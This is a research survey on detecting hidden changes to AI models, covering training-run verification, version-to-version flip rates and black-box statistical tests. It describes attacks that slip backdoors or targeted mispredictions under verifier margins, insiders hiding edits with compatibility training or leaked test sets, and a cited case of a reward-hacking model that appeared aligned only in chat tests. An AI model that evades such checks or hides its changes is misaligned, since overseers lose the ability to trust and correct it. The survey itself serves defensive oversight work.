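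Computers store most weights with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, which is also one reason an unchanged model can give varying answers to the same query.

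*TAO* (2025), which covers checking a model's answers rather than its training, found that results from different devices typically differed by only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per operation, with no steady growth from the first layer to the last. In training, however, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference can carry forward. The verifier has to accept some mismatch, or it will reject honest trainers.

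The acceptable mismatch depends on the equipment. Nguyen and colleagues set their margin at ten times the largest error they saw when re-running their own honest segments, and expressed it as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. For the picture classifier, the margin ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a claimed result could differ from the recomputed one by more than four-fifths of that distance and still pass. In one cheating run, the verifier drew a segment in which the trainer had computed 35 of the 50 steps and faked the rest, but the run passed because the error was 0.58 and the margin for that network was 0.65.

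A margin on total distance also lets an attacker choose how to distribute changes among the weights. Suppose a model has a million weights, each of which may differ by 0.00001 in an honest recomputation. The usual distance measure, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then 0.00001 × √1,000,000 = 0.01. An attacker who leaves every other weight exactly right can change one weight by 0.01, a thousand times the honest error, and still pass. They can also pass by making coordinated changes of 0.00001 to all million weights. Experiments would be needed to determine whether either edit alters the model's behaviour.

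### Attacks that stay inside the margin

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *OVIG*. Their scheme compares gradients, which show how much and in which direction each weight should change to reduce the error on a batch of examples. The verifier re-runs a segment from its recorded start, then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the end point it reached and one at the end point the trainer claimed. It checks the differences between the two from smallest to largest, rather than only their total, which could mask an error concentrated in a few weights. The scheme sets limits on these differences by measuring them across honest runs on different processors and multiplying by three for safety.

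They calibrated the limits on ten types of graphics processor and tested four models: the language models Qwen3-4B (4 billion weights) and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In most tests they trained only part of the model. Even without the safety factor, the check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the safety factor, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest steps when limits set on one dataset were reused on another. The check caught every segment in which the trainer had dropped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision than declared or altered the input data.

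In the next test, the attacker knew the limits in full. At each step, the attacker added a small second gradient to the honest one to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, making the addition as large as the check would allow. The attacker targeted 100 correct predictions that were already close to flipping. Without the check, the attack flipped 86 of the 100 in Qwen3-4B. Within OVIG's limits, it flipped none and typically moved a prediction only 0.0014% of the way to flipping.

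That attack lasted 100 steps. If its effect kept adding up at the same rate over a million steps, it would get about 14% of the way to its target, so it would still fail, but by a smaller margin. A test on a long run would show whether the effect adds up this way.

Su and colleagues' own version of the Proof-of-Learning check, which measures the distance between weights, did much worse. With segments of 2,000 steps, the attack succeeded on all the targets in Qwen3-4B and 11% of those in BERT-large. For ResNet-152, it succeeded on 60% even when the verifier checked single steps. Longer segments need a looser margin, which lets the attacker make larger changes. The edits were small but consequential, which is what makes unlogged changes hard to find. In a separate test with no verification, the attack achieved all ten of its targets in ResNet-152 while overall accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%.

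OVIG's perfect detection rate applies only to segments that the verifier opens. The scheme adds 14.3% to the computation for a million-step run when five verifiers each re-run 25 of its 500 segments, not counting the one-off computation needed to set the limits. An attacker who confines the change to one segment again has a 95% chance of escaping. Su and colleagues try to compensate for this by requiring the trainer to pay a deposit, about $493 in their example, which is lost if any segment fails. The deposit may well deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but it would do little to deter a saboteur who values a backdoor at far more than $493.

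### Removing the margin

If a re-run can reproduce the original exactly, no margin is needed and any difference is a fault. Exact reproduction requires deterministic kernels, low-level programs that do the arithmetic in the same order every time. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their working system for a 7-billion-weight model also rejected both skipped updates and false reports of the training error when it checked those steps.

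Exact replay is harder when the trainer and the verifier use different chips. One earlier method has the trainer record how it rounded, so that another machine can round the same way. Su and colleagues estimate that this method adds 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG does and needs about 1,150 times the storage. Xia and colleagues point to a newer technique that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's graphics processors on an ordinary processor, so verifiers might eventually not need the trainer's chips. For now, a developer checking its own training can normally use the same kind of machine and is better off with exact replay. An outside verifier with different hardware probably needs limits like OVIG's. Even with exact replay, a verifier that re-runs only 50 of a thousand segments will miss a single false one 95% of the time.

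### A faithful run can still be harmful

A successful re-run shows that the checked segments followed the recorded procedure, on the recorded data, from the recorded starting point. The procedure, data or starting point could still be harmful. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope harmful data that the trainer has declared. SciCheck caught every run with corrupted labels only because the verifier repeated the training on the clean dataset both sides had agreed on. If the agreed dataset had contained the corrupted labels, the two results would have matched.

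The starting weights raise the same difficulty, since a backdoor already in snapshot A can survive honest training and remain in B. Liu and Sharma's verifier can confirm that the trainer used the same update program throughout, but it can't see what the program does. A verifier can also search their record to establish whether the trainer used a particular passage of data, but it has to know which passage to look for.

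## Running the same fixed test set on successive versions

A tester can run a fixed test set on each snapshot and compare the answers to look for harm that repeating the training run would miss.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester keeps everything except the model the same, including the questions, the system prompt, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The tester also saves the full text of every answer under an item number, to match each new answer with the earlier answer to the same question. The saved answers may be the only remaining record of an old version. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noted that OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months.

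A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but testers often use another AI model to judge longer ones. If that judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it between two test dates, and the scores could change even if the tested model has not. Testers can avoid this by grading the old and new answers together with the same judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that the judge doesn't have to be perfect, because constant biases cancel out when comparing two versions. This does not hold if the whole change is in something the judge cannot recognise.

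Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and testers need to record whether they switched this on. Kaplan fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned models' answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and the change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models' answers moved steadily further from normal as the harmful share grew. A tester who used only the default setting would have missed most of these changes, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

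Before comparing two versions, the tester should run one unchanged snapshot twice to measure repeat-run noise. Kaplan calls this a null test and pairs it with planted changes of known strength, which show how small a change the test can detect. If the test detects no change, the tester should report how large a change it could have missed. For example, when 1,000 randomly chosen items show no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

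### Why a steady score can hide change

Suppose two snapshots each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| | Later snapshot right | Later snapshot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier snapshot right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Earlier snapshot wrong** | 40 | 160 |

Both versions score 80%, but 80 items, or 8% of the set, have changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse, which a comparison of average scores alone would miss.

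The standard test for paired results like these is McNemar's test. If b items go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. With 50 flips one way and 30 the other, the value is 400/80 = 5, which is significant. With 40 each way it is 0, and it would still be 0 with 400 each way. McNemar's test asks whether the model has become better or worse on balance, so it cannot detect a change that helps as often as it harms.

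To find such a change, the tester compares the total number of flips between the two snapshots with the number that noise alone produces. If two runs of the earlier snapshot differ on 20 of the 1,000 items, other pairs of runs should usually differ on about 11 to 29, assuming that items flip independently. A count of 80 between the earlier and later snapshots is far outside that range. One pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of the noise, so several pairs are better.

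Most of the noise comes from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If an unchanged model answers a question correctly with probability q, the chance that it gets the question right in one of two runs and wrong in the other is 2q(1 − q). That is 50% when q is 0.5 but only about 2% when q is 0.99. Using only questions the model always gets right therefore makes the test much less noisy, but it also hides any loss of ability too small to make an answer wrong.

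Counting flips also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that includes these changes, because users may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes. Wrong-to-wrong changes are also useful for detecting that a model has changed. If a model used to choose B on a ten-option question and now chooses G, it has changed, even if the right answer is D.

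An average can also hide changes in individual topics. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, the overall score did not move, although two of the seven shifted clearly. Kaplan picked those two after seeing the results, so the original questions might have stood out by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiment.

### How often items flip between published versions

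Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate while studying image classifiers. For N test items it is

NFR = (number of items the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) / N

In one comparison, two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, had the same design and training data but started training from different random weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, meaning images that the first copy classified correctly and the second got wrong, replacing the first copy with the second gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy.

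Echterhoff and colleagues found the same pattern in language models when they fine-tuned successive base models for particular tasks, using the same procedure each time. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared released models directly. The table shows some of their multiple-choice results as shares of all items tested. Each wrong-to-right figure is the right-to-wrong figure plus the change in score.

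| Update | Test | Change in score (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | +0.2 | 10.3% | 10.4% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | +8.3 | 3.1% | 11.4% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | −0.6 | 9.2% | 8.6% | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 12.2% | 14.3% | Sheng and Lu |
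| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 7.2% | 21.4% | Sheng and Lu |

The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed the HellaSwag score but flipped about a fifth of the items. Unlike Yan and colleagues, Sheng and Lu calculate the negative flip rate by dividing the number of negative flips by the number of items the old model got right. Llama 3 got 951 items right and Llama 3.1 got 277 of those wrong, so Sheng and Lu report a rate of 29.1%, while Yan and colleagues' definition gives 9.2%. Rates from papers that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

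Flip rates can mislead without a baseline from repeat runs of the same version. When Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary, 49% scored lower after the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. About half would also score lower if the two sets of summaries differed only at random, so the 49% figure alone is not evidence of change.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real changes from noise by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the average score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. By Cacioli's criterion, 306 questions improved reliably and 254 got reliably worse, so the small average gain was the net result of much larger changes in opposite directions.

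The criterion is lenient for borderline questions because it counts a difference of two right answers in ten as reliable. An unchanged model that gets a question right half the time would show a difference at least that large in about half of all comparisons. Still, most of the changes Cacioli reports for Qwen are probably real, since 84% of them were shifts of at least four answers in ten.

Cacioli also tested how well a single run per version detects changes, using Llama 3 and 3.1 with random sampling switched off. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that repeated sampling had classed as changed. They flagged 329 questions, of which 83 showed no reliable change. The lenient criterion may inflate the 42%, but a single run does miss shifts that don't change the model's favoured answer from right to wrong. Three runs per question would be a reasonable compromise, since Cacioli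 estimates that three are enough for a reliability of 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

These updates were all new releases. An unlogged edit could be much smaller and cause far fewer flips, and someone hiding a change could deliberately reduce them further. Yan and colleagues developed a training method that pushes a new model to match the old one, especially where the old one was right. When they trained the same small image classifier twice, this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the overall error by 0.2 percentage points. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) took a weighted average of the old and new models' weights, which cut negative flips by up to two-thirds without losing the new model's gains. Both teams wanted to spare users from new errors, but an insider could use the same methods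 to make an altered model harder to detect.

### Predicting which items will flip

A tester could save time by running only the items most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify these items. They studied five updates within model families, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights and six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They tried measures of one model's uncertainty, such as the probability it gave to its own answer, and measures of how far the two versions disagreed.

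The best signal depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, items the old model had been unsure about were more likely to flip, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same signal had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.64, which is close to guessing. Measures of disagreement between versions helped more often on programming and harder mathematics, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are the least certain because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval.

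Those AUCs also apply only if the tester knows which items the old model got right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted negative flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among those items, but only 0.59 to 0.63 across the whole set. A tester who wants to detect an unknown change therefore has little basis for leaving items out. The updates in this study were ordinary releases, and a deliberate edit might affect quite different items.

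### How many inputs a rare behaviour requires

Some harmful changes affect only a small share of inputs. If a new behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, one randomly chosen input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, that probability must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

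| How often the behaviour appears | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Keeping the test items fixed makes comparisons between versions precise, but the test misses the same inputs every time. A set of 1,000 random items has only a 9.5% chance of including an input that triggers a behaviour found on 1 in 10,000 inputs. Running the same set every week barely improves the chance of catching that behaviour, because a model that behaves normally on all 1,000 items this week will probably do so next week too. Thirty fresh sets of 1,000 would together have a 95% chance of including such an input.

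One sighting of a behaviour is enough to show a change only if the behaviour never occurred before and the tester recognises it. Showing that a rare behaviour has become more common takes far more data. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and a change doubles that rate, a tester with 30,000 inputs would expect about three cases before the change and six after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly 235,000 inputs per snapshot.

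Testers can reduce these numbers by writing questions that are likely to provoke the behaviour. Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one, because answers to the six versions tend to agree. Kaplan therefore treated the 30 questions on each topic, not the 180 wordings, as independent when calculating uncertainty. Targeted questions work only for behaviour that somebody has thought to look for, so they are unlikely to expose a backdoor.

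### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, at a low temperature and with the default system prompt. OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so the comparison did not uncover a hidden update. The study is useful as a test of the method, and it shows how easily a tester can misread the results.

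The result that attracted the most attention came from asking whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many readers concluded that the model had become much less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had measured a change in behaviour, not ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would score 100% and one that always guessed "composite" would score 0%. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had shifted in the opposite direction. In its written reasoning, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible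 divisors and then stated a conclusion without doing the divisions. They thought fine-tuning had probably changed which answer each model tended to guess.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labeled nearly every number composite, which yields about 50% accuracy on a balanced set. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

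The March score of 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was mostly guessing, probably because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March.

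That match does not prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning for eight numbers and judged the logic mostly sound. The revised test shows that the model's behaviour changed, but it cannot rule out the shortcut, so it does not settle whether GPT-4 lost any mathematical ability. A developer looking for unlogged changes would have had good reason to investigate after either version.

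The programming results depended heavily on the grading method. Chen and colleagues submitted each model's unedited answers to 50 programming problems to an automatic checker. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version had begun adding formatting marks that prevented the checker from running its code. With the extra text removed, the success rate instead rose from 52% to 70%. The model had become better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Discovering this required the model's full answers as well as its scores.

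On US medical licensing questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The clearest evidence that such changes exceed noise comes from 1,506 opinion questions, on which Chen and colleagues also compared repeat runs of the same version. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June versions, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Because noise more than doubled from one version to the next, a tester should measure it on both snapshots.

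### When the test set becomes known

A fixed test set becomes less useful if its questions leak into the training data, because the model can then learn the answers. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed this leakage, called contamination, among three hard problems in evaluating language models. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid it by choosing recent programming problems, whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022.

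Even if a test set never leaks, developers may also keep adjusting a model until it passes that kind of test, and the score may then improve more than the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Kaplan cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat during training became misaligned more generally. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaplan could not rule this out but found no sign of it, since the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others.

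Leakage of the test questions is particularly harmful when the aim is to catch tampering. An insider who knows the questions can train an altered model to give the old answers, and the comparison will show few or no changed answers.

The usual remedy is to keep part of the test set secret or replace part of it regularly. A tester might keep 500 items fixed and another 500 secret. If the score rises by eight points on the fixed items but only one point on the secret items, the fixed items have probably leaked or developers have tuned the model to them. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 3.5 points if about 8% of the items in each half change between right and wrong from one version to the next.

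Test questions are hard to keep secret when the tester uses an endpoint, because the provider receives every question sent. A customer can use a secret question once without warning, but the provider may then have it on record. A developer testing its own checkpoints can keep the questions from the staff who train the model, although someone still has to hold them.

Replacing items makes versions harder to compare, because a new question has no earlier answer to compare against. A developer who has kept the old checkpoint can run the new question on both snapshots, which only takes extra computing time. A customer often cannot do this, because the provider may have withdrawn the old version. The customer can instead replace a small share of the items each time, after running old and new items side by side on the current version. If a fifth of the set changes each month, four-fifths can still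 be compared directly with the month before, but after five months none of the original items remain. A customer who wants to detect slow drift over a year needs to keep some items permanently and accept the risk that they will leak.

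## Statistical tests for a model that can only be queried

A customer who can only query a model may just need to know whether it has changed, not which abilities have changed. A statistical test can determine this with far fewer queries than a fixed test set and without grading the answers. The tester checks whether today's outputs come from the same probability distribution as the outputs recorded earlier.

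Statisticians call this a two-sample test. P is the distribution of answers on the earlier date, and Q is the distribution today. The tester starts from the null hypothesis that P = Q, collects a sample of answers on each date, and computes a number that is larger when the samples differ more. The p-value is the chance of getting a number at least that large if nothing has changed. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a limit chosen beforehand, often 5%. That limit is the false-alarm rate of each test. The power of the test is the chance that it raises an alarm when the model has changed.

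A 5% limit on the false-alarm rate is too loose for hourly monitoring, since it would allow about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed.

### Why an unchanged endpoint varies

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit. The server turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 1, the leader has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 99.995% chance at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the server simply takes the token with the highest logit.

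The logits also fluctuate, because rounding depends on the chip and on how many users' requests the server handles together in a batch. Chauvin and colleagues note that most of the programs that do the arithmetic give identical results if the whole batch repeats, but a customer cannot control which other requests are in the batch.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) points out that setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't guarantee identical answers. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

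Batch sizes vary with traffic, so a baseline recorded in one quiet hour may not represent the same model on a busy afternoon. Recording the baseline over several days is safer.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares samples of ordinary text. The tester picks prompts, collects several answers to each on both dates, and measures the distance between the two sets of answers.

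Free-text answers rarely repeat. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so two samples of 50-token answers may have no complete answer in common even if they come from the same model. A test that counted identical answers would therefore need enormous samples. Gao and colleagues instead give credit for partial similarity. Their score k(y, y′) is the number of positions where answers y and y′ have the same token, and they compare only answers to the same prompt.

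They combine these scores into a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(y₃, y₄)] − 2E[k(y₁, y₃)]

Here E means the average, y₁ and y₂ are two different answers from the earlier date, and y₃ and y₄ are two from the later date. If the model has not changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, and the terms cancel.

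For example, the earlier answers might be "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the later ones "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two earlier answers match at two positions, and so do the two later ones. Pairing each earlier answer with each later one gives four pairs, of which two match at one position and two at none, for an average of 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. Two answers from each date are too few to show that the model changed, but with hundreds of answers, the MMD should be near zero if the model is unchanged.

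The tester can set a threshold for the MMD by drawing many more pairs of samples from the reference model and measuring how much the MMD varies by chance. This is possible when anyone can download the reference model's weights, but a customer comparing an endpoint with its own past cannot draw more samples from the earlier version. The customer can instead use a permutation test, which pools all the answers, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this test may lose some power.

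The tests covered five open models from the Mistral and Llama families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each test used 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. With an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text to recognise it later). Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

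The method also detected fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate and found that the test had more than 50% power after one pass through the data (42 steps). Power stayed above 50% when the training examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia extracts. This matters because a tester usually doesn't know what an altered model was trained to do. Full fine-tuning seems to change answers on unrelated subjects enough for a test to detect.

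Counting matches position by position can miss a change, because the MMD can be zero for two different distributions, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. Suppose a model that checks chemicals answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half. After a change, it answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Each word is as common as before in its position, so the MMD remains zero however many answers the tester collects. Changes in real text would rarely be so neat. Some other similarity scores can separate any two distributions, but Gao and colleagues found that the ones they tried needed larger samples.

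Dima and colleagues reduce each text to a few measurements, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. For each measurement they apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of values in one sample with the spread in another. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests, reaching 64% for 20 independent tests at the 5% level. Dima and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each test in this example. Using samples of fictional reviews and news stories, their method could distinguish different OpenAI models, which is easier than detecting a light edit to one model.

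### Log-probability tracking

When an endpoint returns log probabilities, they give the tester far more information per query than the text does. Chauvin and colleagues send the single-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Providers that support this return 5 to 20 log probabilities. These values describe the distribution before a token is sampled, so the only noise is fluctuation in the logits.

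The tester repeats the request N times on each date and averages the log probabilities of each token. The statistic is

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of different tokens seen, āᵢ is the mean log probability of token i on the earlier date, and b̄ᵢ is its mean on the later date. A token that appears in some replies may fall outside the top candidates in others. Chauvin and colleagues then fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher.

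The following invented case has two tokens and three requests on each date.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98 | −2.00, −2.03, −1.97 |
| Earlier mean | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Later requests | −1.10, −1.12, −1.08 | −1.80, −1.83, −1.77 |
| Later mean | −1.10 | −1.80 |

The means differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so S = 0.15. For the permutation test, the tester pools the six replies and considers every way to divide them into two groups of three. There are 20 ways, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as large as 0.15. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is not significant at the 5% level even though the two sets of replies do not overlap. Four requests on each date would lower it to 2/70, or 2.9%. With ten on each date, as Chauvin and colleagues used in their tests, there are 184,756 divisions, so the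 tester tries a random selection of them.

In the example, token A's probability fell from about 37% to 33%, and token B's rose from 14% to 17%. A tester who could see only which token the server drew would need roughly 2,000 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift.

The permutation test assumes that requests are interchangeable if the endpoint has not changed. If a tester sends ten requests in the same second, they may share a batch and a chip, and their outputs may differ from yesterday's ten for that reason alone. Spacing the requests out makes the assumption more realistic.

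Prompt length mattered little. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts and found that the longest, at about 33 tokens, had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest.

The method fails on most endpoints because they do not return log probabilities. Providers can also make the method's requests more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for such requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. The method also misses changes that do not affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early.

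### Border-input tracking

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. The tester finds prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, and sends them at a temperature of zero, or as close to zero as the endpoint allows. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, so an endpoint that used to alternate between the two tokens starts returning only one of them.

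The theory behind this treats change detection as a matter of signal and noise. For a small change to the weights in the direction h, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) hᵀJᵀΣ(p)Jh

The matrix J gives the sensitivity of each logit to each weight, so Jh is the resulting change in the logits. Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of the randomly drawn token and measures how uncertain that draw is. For a small change, the best possible test needs a number of queries inversely proportional to SNR².

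The expression becomes simpler if only two tokens are plausible. Call their probabilities p and 1 − p, and suppose the change moves their logits by a and b. Then

SNR² = p(1 − p)(a − b)² / τ²

Lowering the temperature raises SNR² by shrinking the divisor τ², but it usually also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which lowers SNR² by shrinking p(1 − p). The table shows SNR² for a − b = 1; for other differences, SNR² is the table value times (a − b)².

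| Temperature | Logits tied | One logit ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

When the top two tokens are tied, p stays at one half at every temperature, so the ratio equals 1/(4τ²) and grows without limit as τ approaches zero. When one token leads by a gap Δ, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−Δ/τ), which shrinks much faster than τ², so the ratio falls to zero. Tied prompts are therefore most useful for detecting small changes at low temperature, where ordinary prompts are almost useless. A tied prompt cannot detect a change that moves both tied logits by exactly the same amount, but a random change to the weights would almost never do that.

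Suppose a change raises one of two tied logits by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the token's probability goes from 50% to 51.2%, and the tester would need more than 12,000 queries to have a good chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes from 50% to 99.3%, and a few dozen queries would make the change obvious.

If logits could take any value, two tokens would almost never tie exactly. Ties occur in practice because computers store logits with limited precision, and because noise from batching and hardware keeps reordering tokens whose logits are nearly equal. This test partly depends on that noise, even though it makes other tests harder.

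The tester finds border prompts by trial and error. In the laboratory tests, the researchers generated 20,000 very short prompts for each model, sent each one three times, and kept those that produced more than one first token. Sending a perfectly tied prompt three times reveals the tie 75% of the time, and the researchers calculate that three is the most efficient number unless more than three-quarters of candidates are tied. They found between 105 and 1,182 border prompts per model. They also found at least one for 73% of 131 live endpoints after trying 1,000 single-token prompts, and for 78% after trying 2,000 and allowing some models to write reasoning first. A border prompt for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border prompt for a different model, so a customer must repeat the search after a confirmed change.

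The simplest decision rule raises an alarm if any token appears on one date and not on the other. If k tokens are tied, and the tester takes n₁ samples on the first date and n₂ on the second, the false-alarm rate for one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 earlier samples and 10 later ones, the false-alarm rate is about 0.2%. With only three later samples it is 25%, because an unchanged endpoint will return the same token three times in a row that often. The researchers chose three later samples of each of five prompts to balance accuracy and cost, because they found that several prompts can work better than one for the same number of queries. In their laboratory tests they also replaced the strict rule with a graded score, since calculating an AUC requires a threshold that can be varied. They scored each prompt by the total variation distance, which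 is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares on the two dates, and averaged the scores over the five prompts.

For a perfectly tied prompt, three identical answers give a distance of 1/2 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. The average over five prompts is therefore 1/2 only if each prompt gets three identical answers. On an unchanged endpoint, this happens about once in 1,024 checks, or eight or nine times a year if the tester checks every hour. A change that breaks all five ties produces this result every time. Real border prompts are not perfectly balanced, and a very small change may break only some of the ties, so actual error rates will be higher.

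### Laboratory results on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It produces 58 altered variants of a model: ten by ordinary fine-tuning, ten by LoRA (a lighter kind of fine-tuning), 22 by pruning (setting some weights to zero), and 16 by adding random noise to every weight. The size of the change doubles from one variant to the next. Fine-tuning ranges from one training example to 512, and pruning from about a thousandth of the weights to all of them. The training examples are real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what such models already produce, which makes the change hard to detect.

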